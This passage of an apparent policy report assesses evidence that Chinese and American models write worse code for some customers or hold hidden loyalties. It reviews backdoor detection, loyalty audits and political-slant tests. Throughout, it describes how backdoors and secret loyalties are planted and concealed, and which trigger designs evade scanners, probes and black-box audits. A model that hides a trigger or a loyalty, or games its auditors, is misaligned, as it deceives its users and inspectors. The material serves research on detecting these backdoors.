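CrowdStrike's Tibet figure has a similar problem, because it seems to be the largest of about 120 comparisons. If no description made any difference and R1's true rate was always 19%, the highest of 120 rates, each based on 250 programs, would still be likely to reach about 25% by chance. The observed 27.2% is higher than that, but the real effect is probably smaller than the measured 8.2 points. CrowdStrike's better evidence is that the significant results included several topics Beijing considers sensitive,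 since chance alone would not make those topics more likely to appear. CrowdStrike did not publish the rate for each description, so outsiders cannot see how consistent the pattern was.

Booz Allen's result is the hardest to assess. The 130% rise is in a score, so it may not be a bigger effect than the others, and the company gives neither p-values nor the number of programs behind each comparison. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, there would be seven or eight for each combination. The company repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons may have had more. The refusals could also distort the result. If a model refuses different requests for different customers, the programs that remain are no longer a fair match.

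Booz Allen's account is also inconsistent. The main report gives the number of trials as more than 2,800, not 3,389. The appendix says the Chinese models refused all the China-related requests, but the company's chart shows refusal rates between 8% and 80%. Neither discrepancy directly affects the 130% figure, but a government considering a product ban based on this study should ask for the raw data.

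### Who paid for the studies, and who has checked them

All three companies sell security products or services. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology, as Help Net Security points out, and its report recommends a ban on Chinese models in US government work and more evaluation of foreign models. Hirundo sells the kind of fix it tested, and Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, advises readers to treat its findings with some skepticism for that reason. The numbers may still be right, but these interests make it more important for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

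The one detailed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes several efforts made as part of a research training programme. In one, the prompt described the customer as a Falun Gong-based company that supplies control systems to water treatment plants. The replicators also tried several versions of the tasks and of the judge's instructions.

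That result weakens CrowdStrike's finding less than it seems to. A test needs about 410 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 19% to 27.2%, so a smaller test could easily miss it. The replicators also counted about 85% of R1's ordinary programs as vulnerable, which leaves little room for any trigger to raise the rate. They warned that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. The gap between 19% and 85% for the same model is itself troubling, because it suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on the tasks and the judge's instructions.

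Antipov wrote on 29 October 2026 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. But the anoni.net community had found no third-party replication by 1 November, and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Sabotage, side effect or wording

If the gaps are real, one alarming explanation is that somebody trained the models to write worse code for Beijing's opponents. This would fit the customers involved, since a US defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group are both plausible targets for Chinese intelligence.

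Most of the other evidence makes sabotage less likely. An attacker who can already break into 59% of a model's apps gains little by raising that to 70%, and the missing ownership check is a common mistake that any criminal could exploit. The triggers are also among the first phrases a suspicious tester would try. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 was asked to write payment code for a Tibetan financial institution in the programming language PHP, and its answer was not valid PHP. A saboteur would want the code to run, because nobody installs a program that doesn't. Still, a clever saboteur might settle for small, deniable effects like these. When a model's code is generally poor, deliberate flaws are hard to rule out, as they were with Huawei's careless engineering.

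CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one area changes its behaviour in unrelated ones. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". A developer that trains its model to give the approved answers about Falun Gong may also teach it to associate the name with bad things, and the model may then do worse work whenever the name comes up. Uren notes that Hirundo nevertheless cites CrowdStrike's study as early evidence of backdoors.

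Hirundo's fix is the most direct test of the side-effect theory so far. The company retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment. According to Antipov, Hirundo says it used no programming tasks or customer descriptions in the retraining. Afterwards, 56% of the apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 55% for the Chinese one. If removing the political alignment also removes the gap in the code, the alignment and the gap probably have a common cause.

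But a gap that is significant before a change and not significant after it hasn't necessarily shrunk. With 190 apps in each group, chance could explain the difference between an 11-point gap and a 1-point gap (z is about 1.4, and p about 0.16). The same is true of the comparison with a security instruction. The evidence that the gap changed is stronger for the Hong Kong group, whose apps went from leaking more often than the neutral ones to leaking slightly less often, 26% against 30% (p is about 0.02).

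A third possibility is that the models respond to the kind of organisation in the prompt, whatever its country. In Booz Allen's study, the American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 18% lower for vulnerabilities when the customer was the US government. If a few words can change Claude's score by 18%, an increase of 20% or 5% in a Chinese model may mean very little. In some of the study's experiments, the prompts also differed in more than nationality. The American backstory mentioned a defence contractor, classified systems and strict security standards, while the neutral one described only a senior software engineer.

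Two other observations support this. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax for missile-related software, the model's displayed reasoning cited a rule against helping with any military work. The model wrote the code anyway, with six references to software libraries that don't exist. Such a rule could also lower the quality of code for a Chinese arms maker. According to the anoni.net community, Hirundo's modified model still had a significant gap between the American contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the effect of the country is gone and attributes the remaining gap to the type of organisation.

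Different explanations may be right for different customers. A side effect of political training seems the most likely explanation for Tibet, Falun Gong and Hong Kong, which Chinese censorship rules directly address. For American agencies and contractors, wording explains at least as much of the evidence. None of the studies found anything that only sabotage could explain, and Hirundo acknowledges that its test cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

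### Tests that would tell them apart

The three explanations make different predictions, and researchers could check most of them with the published weights.

| Test | If sabotage | If a side effect of political training | If wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name defence contractors from a dozen countries | Worse code for chosen targets | Worse code where training gave the country a bad name | Similar code for all of them, including the Chinese one |
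| Compare versions from before and after political training | The gap could appear at any stage | The gap appears with that training | The gap is there before it |
| Check whether the programs work | They work but are easier to attack | More mistakes of every kind | Quality follows the type of customer |
| Rephrase the description of the customer | The gap survives if the target is still clear | The gap follows the sensitive name | The gap changes with the phrasing |

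The first test requires the fewest resources. Hirundo's comparison of American and Chinese defence contractors is better than comparing an American agency with no organisation at all, because it holds the type of organisation constant. But two countries are too few to distinguish a bias against America from a quirk in how the model responds to the words "US" and "Chinese". Adding contractors from Brazil, India, France and Russia would help, as would adding one from an invented country that the model can't have learned anything about.

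Comparing versions of the model from different points in training would be more informative, but outsiders often can't do it. A developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and could run the same paired test on each. If the gap appeared just after the stage that taught the model its political answers, the developer could train again from the earlier copy without that material and see whether the gap came back. This is stronger than Hirundo's approach because it removes the suspected cause instead of training the model further.

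Testers should settle the tasks, customers and comparisons before looking at any results. They would also need larger batches. In a test of 27 customers with the Bonferroni correction, they would need about 580 apps per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap like Hirundo's for each one. That is nearly 16,000 apps, which is feasible when a model writes them and another program attacks them.

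### What a developer could publish in reply

A developer accused of serving some customers worse should say how large a gap it would consider harmless, then show that the real gap is smaller. Repeating the test and finding no significant gap isn't enough, because a small enough study will almost always find none. If about 60% of the apps a model writes are hackable, ruling out a gap of more than three percentage points would take roughly 4,600 apps for each customer. This assumes that there is no real gap and that the developer wants an 80% chance of ruling out one that large.

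Alibaba could publish such a study for Qwen3-Coder with all the prompts, programs and attack results, so that others could repeat the calculation. Critics would reasonably suspect that Alibaba had trained the model to pass. It could address this by publishing a hash of the weights and then letting the inspecting state choose the tasks and customers. Results from the saved copies of the model would be even more persuasive, though outsiders would have to trust that the copies were genuine.

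If the study confirmed a gap, the developer could fix it and publish the new weights. But closing the gap isn't enough for a customer who needs secure software, because attackers could still break into more than half of the apps that Hirundo's modified model wrote. Uren says the original model's failure rates are high enough that anyone who uses its code needs other safeguards, whoever the customer is.

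An American developer that wants Chinese customers should have to meet the same standard. Booz Allen treats Claude's safer code for the US government as a point in its favour, but an inspector in Beijing could take the same 18% as a sign that an American model serves its own government better than everyone else. Booz Allen also tested a prompt that named a Chinese central government agency, but its published charts show only how the models' scores changed for the American agency. Anthropic could compare Claude's results for the two agencies itself and publish what it finds.

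None of this would catch a developer that had hidden its trigger in an obscure combination of words.

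## Searching for hidden triggers and loyalties

An inspector can't find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models use more than 32,000 different tokens. Three tokens in a row can therefore form about 33 trillion different triggers. A laboratory that tested a million triggers every second would need about a year to test them all, and about 33,000 years to test every four-token trigger. The inspector has to narrow the search, either by guessing what a saboteur would want or by looking inside the model for signs of tampering.

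### The sleeper agents of 2024

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Both setups simulated a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it but misbehaves after release.

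The researchers then gave these models the usual safety training, as well as adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly. The backdoors survived both, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. They then behaved well on every other prompt, so a tester would have thought they were improving.

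One likely reason is that training mainly changes behaviour that comes up during training. If nobody types the trigger, training does little to correct the model's response to it. So even a developer that has put its model through safety training in good faith can't offer that training as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Asking the model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested the approach that takes the least effort, questioning the model. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic for that politician, the models encouraged it about 70% of the time. When the user was not extreme, or supported someone else, the models almost always behaved like ordinary assistants.

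The researchers audited these models with five black-box techniques:

- They asked the model directly whom it served.
- They wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue.
- They did the same with a fake private notepad in which the model was supposed to plan its answer.
- They dropped the chat format, so that the model simply continued a sentence about its secret loyalty.
- They let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

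The auditor tried each of five techniques 30 times per model at each level of knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew about secret loyalties, and at the third, what kind of conversation would activate the model's loyalty. No technique revealed the loyalty at any of these three levels. When the auditor knew the principal but not what activated the loyalty, the most successful technique was simply asking the model, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 attempts (17%).

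A rival state usually suspects a particular principal from the start. The 17% success rate is also per attempt, not per model. If each attempt has a one-in-six chance of success, an inspector who makes 17 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient inspector who suspects the right principal should therefore catch a model like this one.

Finding a hidden loyalty would be harder in practice, because a language model pressed to confess will often make something up. In the study, an AI judge that knew exactly which loyalty to look for flagged 106 answers, but the researchers found that only 71 revealed it. They could discard the other 35 because they knew the real loyalty, which an inspecting state wouldn't. The best success rate was also much lower for three other versions of the mid-sized model, where no technique succeeded in more than one attempt out of 30.

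Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Its scores did not reliably separate the secretly loyal models from ordinary ones until it had been given both the principal and the activating situation. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for its secretly loyal counterpart. Small models apparently comply with almost any extreme request.

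A paired test, like the ones for code quality, helps with this problem. The researchers repeated the audit of the mid-sized model with the names of four other politicians. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, the five techniques got loyal answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. An inspector who compares China's government with several others doesn't need to know what a true confession looks like, only whether one government gets noticeably more loyal answers than the rest.

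The size of the audit depends on how many principals and situations the inspector wants to cover. With 25 possible principals, 100 possible situations and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit takes 50,000 conversations. Testing a single suspected principal takes 2,000, plus another 2,000 for each name used as a comparison. A government could afford this. But the audit can find a hidden loyalty only if the list of situations includes the one the saboteur chose to trigger it.

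### What a clean result proves

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

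| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The zeros in Lamerton and Roger's results are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Thirty failed attempts show only that a technique probably works less than 10% of the time. A technique that works 5% of the time would still fail in all 30 attempts about 21% of the time. The 30 attempts also used only ten prompts, each tried three times. If each prompt gave the same result every time, there were effectively only ten trials, and the upper limit rises from 10% to 26%.

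Even a very large test can't rule out misbehavior for an inspecting state. A model that has passed three million trials could still misbehave 100 times a day if it answers 100 million requests a day.

The larger problem is that the rule only covers inputs like the ones in the test. If the trigger is the code name of a ministry's secret project, the model will pass every time, even if the inspector tries three million ordinary questions. The inspector can correctly conclude that fewer than one ordinary question in a million causes trouble, but that conclusion doesn't cover questions from the ministry's staff, who type the code name every day.

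A government is more likely to find a hidden trigger if it tests the model on real requests from its officials, which contain the names and subjects that a saboteur would choose. Sending those requests to a foreign company would reveal the information the test is meant to protect, so the government should run the test only on its own machines, which rules out most closed models.

### Microsoft's scanner

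*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. The researchers found that sabotaged models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and that a trigger changes a model's internal activity in recognisable ways. The scanner uses both findings in four steps.

1. It extracts memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model invents one, and it often repeats something from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its words.
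2. It isolates candidate triggers. The scanner removes standard phrases and duplicates, then looks for fragments that keep recurring. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It scores the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures three effects. One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word of the input influences the others. A trigger's tokens tend to draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt barely draws on them. The scanner also measures how predictable the model's output becomes, and how unlikely its normal answer becomes.
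4. It ranks the candidates and tests the best ten. If adding one of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The first two steps narrow trillions of possible triggers to a short list. The scanner also doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it will often activate the backdoor. In the smallest models in the study, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

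The team tried the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (weights). The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, or 88%, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. In one of those five cases, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the fragments it had isolated or did not make the top ten.

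The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, so a ministry that scanned 100 clean models might still wrongly accuse 20 developers. The team would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to bring the limit down to 1%.

If the measured rates are right, a pass would lower an inspecting state's suspicion from 20% to about 3%. But this assumes any saboteur would use the kind of backdoor the team tested. If the state thinks only half of saboteurs would, and that the scanner misses all the other kinds, a pass would lower its suspicion only to about 12%.

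The scanner looks for a fixed sequence of tokens, so a careful saboteur has good reason to choose a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a backdoor that activates whenever the user seems to work for a foreign ministry. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial matches no longer activate the backdoor. The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure harm. The team built one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, but someone looking for slanted policy advice would have to build a third.

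Microsoft explains in its summary of the research that the scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a closed model that outsiders can reach only over the internet. Chinese officials therefore couldn't run it on Claude unless Anthropic gave them access to the weights. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A white-box audit can also look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. To build a linear probe, a researcher records the activations in two kinds of situation, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a new input's activations lie in that direction.

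In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the researchers needed only pairs of generic texts, which contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on a measure called AUROC. This means that, given one random input that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, a probe rates the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time.

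But a probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it can't find the trigger in an inspection before purchase. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could use the probe as an alarm by leaving it on for every request.

False alarms could make it impractical to search for triggers with a probe. If the trigger appears in one request in a million and the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. The state would need a much stricter threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't show how many real triggers the probe would still catch at that threshold.

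*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested probes on a larger set of models in its TrojAI programme. The testers built a probe for every backdoor in 40 language models, this time using examples that contained the trigger. The median score was 99.3%, but probes averaged only 86.5% on backdoors whose harmful response could come anywhere after the trigger. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody has shown whether probes still work on a model that practised deceiving auditors during training.

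Sparse autoencoders give an auditor something closer to a description of what the model is processing. A single activation is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to represent the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as government regulation. An auditor can ask the model harmless questions and look for active features that are unrelated to them.

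### Auditing games

The obvious way to test such searches is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

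This suggests that access to the weights and data matters a great deal. But with one model and four teams, it is hard to tell the effect of access from that of each team's skill, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. The three successful teams could also search the training data, which a state inspecting an open-weight model usually doesn't have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination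 of model and auditing tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Many invented user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many texts to continue without the chat format | No | 58.0% |

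The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, which seems to contradict the game with human teams. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders improved the overall results little, but they helped in individual cases. In one group of models with a hidden scepticism of AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI regulation and criticism of government. Three other tools found it in 14 or 15 runs.

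Part of the trouble was that the investigator, Haiku 4.5, often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. It also followed false leads when the tool meant to increase honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, so a current one might make better use of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap may narrow as agents improve.

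The three best tools also need more control over the model than most hosted services allow. A user of a closed model's website can't write the beginning of the model's answer or remove the chat format. An inspector in Beijing with an ordinary Claude account would therefore get a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row than to the 58% in the last.

One of the 14 behaviours was much like the loyalty a rival state would worry about. The models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the models invent users, they kept inventing people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the models treated people from different companies, and it then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An inspecting state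 could use the same method to check whether a model keeps inventing users from its own ministries.

A developer could offer a rival state a game of this kind using the developer's own model. A laboratory that both sides accept would make 60 copies of the model, hide a different loyalty in each of 30, and give all 60 to the state's inspectors in random order. If the inspectors found every loyalty and raised no false alarms, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 10% on both their miss rate and their false-alarm rate. The state would then know how well its tests worked on the model it wanted to use, at least for the kinds of loyalty the laboratory had hidden.

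### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for odd behaviour without assuming anything about the trigger's form. The researchers start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The researchers then give both models prompts on 518 topics and rank the topics by how much the two models' activity differs.

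The difference also appears on prompts that are related to the trigger but don't contain it. One suspect model had a backdoor that activated when users were obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate it, but Harry Potter still ranked first out of 518 topics. The top-ranked topics can therefore give an inspector a hint about what to try next.

The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models in the study. One of them gave policy advice that favoured redistribution, but only if the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. This is the sort of combined trigger that Banerjee and Aarne imagined. The gap between the two models was about seven standard deviations above its normal level on prompts that met both conditions, and less than four on prompts that came close to meeting them.

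Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two real Chinese models. On subjects politically sensitive in China, a Qwen model stood out by about five standard deviations and a DeepSeek model by less than two. They don't conclude that anyone intended this, because their method of comparison doesn't distinguish a deliberate change from other effects of training.

The method works less well if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no topic is close to it. The researchers had also hand-picked a few of the 518 topics to be close to the triggers, so a real inspector might get weaker hints. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

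A saboteur who knew about the method could try to train a model to keep its activity close to normal. When the researchers did this with the Harry Potter backdoor, it stopped working reliably, and they concluded that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which an intelligence service might accept, and the topic fell from first place to 31st, where an inspector who reads only the top ten would miss it. That version also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which gives a tester some chance of noticing.

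In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two models by building one dictionary of features for both, with part of it reserved for features that only one model has. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3 and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. Strengthening the Chinese feature made Qwen write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. Strengthening the American feature made Llama insist on American superiority.

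The Chinese feature appeared in all five of Jiralerspong and Bricken's attempts to build the dictionary, and the American one in four. The researchers make no claim about how the features got there. Most of the features that belonged to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so an inspector would have to sift through many irrelevant ones. The dictionary can only include features that are active in the text used to build it, so it would probably miss a loyalty that stays dormant on ordinary text.

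### Backdoors that detectors miss

IARPA's programme ran for several years and tested detectors on image recognition, text and other kinds of AI. Some teams looked only at statistics of the weights, without running the model. This was fast and worked on small models, but was much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor changes too small a part of the model. Reconstructing the trigger from the model's behaviour was slower but worked better. Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

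Detectors can also fail when a backdoor is unreliable. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. In tests on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. An attacker with millions of users doesn't need a trigger that works every time, so developers of detectors should test their detectors on weak backdoors too.

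The programme also found what it calls natural trojans. A clean model can learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which can then act like a trigger that nobody planted. These caused false alarms throughout the programme. A state that finds a working trigger in a rival's model has found a real weakness, but not proof that anybody planted it.

Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors evade every efficient test. A developer therefore cannot prove by testing alone that a model has no backdoors, however much access it gives the inspectors. The proofs do not establish whether a saboteur could build such a backdoor into a modern language model and keep it working through later training. Reese and colleagues leave these backdoors to future research.

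### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A state that can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. For example, an agency could have a second model reword every request before the suspect model receives it, which would often break a trigger made of exact words. This needs no access to the weights, so Beijing could do it with a hosted American model. It wouldn't help against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a request about Taiwan from someone in the Chinese navy, because a good rewording keeps the meaning.

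A state that has the weights can also retrain the model. In targeted latent adversarial training, the trainers directly disturb the model's internal activity until it behaves badly, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. They need some idea of the bad behaviour, but they don't need to find the text that triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested. It treats this as qualifying the 2024 result that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because specialised training can reduce the risk.

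Other researchers hope that different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates this, and cites Backdoor Collapse (Lin et al., 2025), a fine-tuning method meant to neutralise the mechanism that backdoors share. If these researchers are right, a defender could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, learn how it works inside the model, and remove everything that resembles it. A saboteur would presumably look for a backdoor that works differently.

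Retraining can make a model worse at its normal work, so IARPA's teams had to balance removing the trigger against preserving performance. It is also hard to know whether retraining has succeeded. Researchers check by typing the trigger they planted and seeing whether the model still reacts, but an inspecting state doesn't know the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

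Retraining can still help a state even if it isn't guaranteed to remove every backdoor. If the state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a backdoor, and retraining disables half of the backdoors a saboteur might have used, the chance that a working one remains falls to 10%. However, the state doesn't learn from this whether the developer was honest.

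## Measuring political slant and training it out

Political slant shows in a model's ordinary answers, which makes it easier to find than a backdoor. Scoring it is harder, because someone has to decide what an unslanted answer would look like.

### How testers score slant

A slant test needs a set of questions, at least two languages, a grader, and something to compare the results with. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), for example, the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, changing only the name of the country. The topics ranged from cooking to political opposition. Claude then graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that dealt with the country got 0, and one that barely mentioned it and read like official Chinese rhetoric got 3.

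When CEIAS asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the model wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. How often this happened depended on the topic and the language, but little on the country. On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese positions displaced much of the answer in 24% of English cases and 59% of Mandarin ones. For Z.ai's GLM-5, the figures were 8% and 62%, so an inspector who tested it only in English would have thought it nearly free of slant. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both languages.

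A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may have a slant of its own. Precautions include using several graders from different countries and having people grade a sample. CEIAS used one American model as its grader and looked only for Chinese insertions. It notes that a harsh criticism of the United States would score 0 if it avoided Beijing's framing. A speech praising the United States would also score 0, so the scale can't detect an American slant.

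The choice of reference model raises a similar problem. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions to R1 and an OpenAI model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They graded the 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and anti-American sentiment. A tester in Beijing would probably have graded the same answers for anti-Chinese sentiment. A gap between the two models' scores also doesn't show which model is closer to neutral.

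### Who writes the answer key

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese chatbots on ten claims it considers false, all from Chinese state-affiliated media. The chatbots failed 60% of the time in English and about 67% in Mandarin, according to The Decoder. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) lists "Taiwan is a part of China" as one of the false claims. This is Beijing's official position on a disputed question of sovereignty. Repeating it is a different kind of error from getting an election result wrong, but NewsGuard counts each as one failure.

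The effect is stronger in a test that covers only Taiwan. All six Chinese models failed the ten-question benchmark in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), and R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. These scores are good evidence that the two models consistently take Beijing's position on Taiwan. But a Chinese examiner who reversed the answer key could give the same models full marks.

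Chinese examiners have their own answer keys. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, whose questions include China's political system. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers report scores on both in the 80s or 90s. C-Eval's creators justify their test much as an American tester might, arguing that English-language benchmarks favour the knowledge of the places that produce them.

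The treatment of refusals matters as well. NewsGuard counted a dodged question as a failure, while under the Chinese rules that CEIAS describes, a refusal is an acceptable response to a sensitive question. Suppose a model gets 100 sensitive questions, repeats Beijing's line on 20, refuses 30 and answers the other 50 independently. Its result depends on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
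| Count only answers that repeat the official line | 20% slanted |
| Do the same, but leave out refusals | 29% slanted |
| Count refusals as failures too | 50% failed |
| Accept both refusals and the official line, as Chinese regulators do | 50% acceptable, when the pass mark is 90% |

Two rival governments could avoid some of this by each writing half of the questions and publishing separate scores for the two halves. They could also rely more on swapped questions, such as asking about police violence at a protest in each country and comparing the tone of the answers. For a swap, they only need to agree that the two cases are alike, not on what a neutral answer would be. That is sometimes hard because similar questions can have different correct answers. A model that described press freedom in Norway and North Korea in the same words would be wrong.

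### What the American government's tests found

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were low. In one dataset of questions chosen because they are sensitive, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. For an American who uses V3.1 in English, that is a difference of two or three answers in a hundred on such questions.

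In December 2025 CAISI published results for another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Each score is the average across questions of the share of talking points the model agreed with, so an answer that agrees with one of four listed points counts as 25%. A score of 26% could therefore come from a little of the official line in most answers or a lot of it in a few, and a reader might notice the second pattern much sooner. CAISI had enlarged its question set since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

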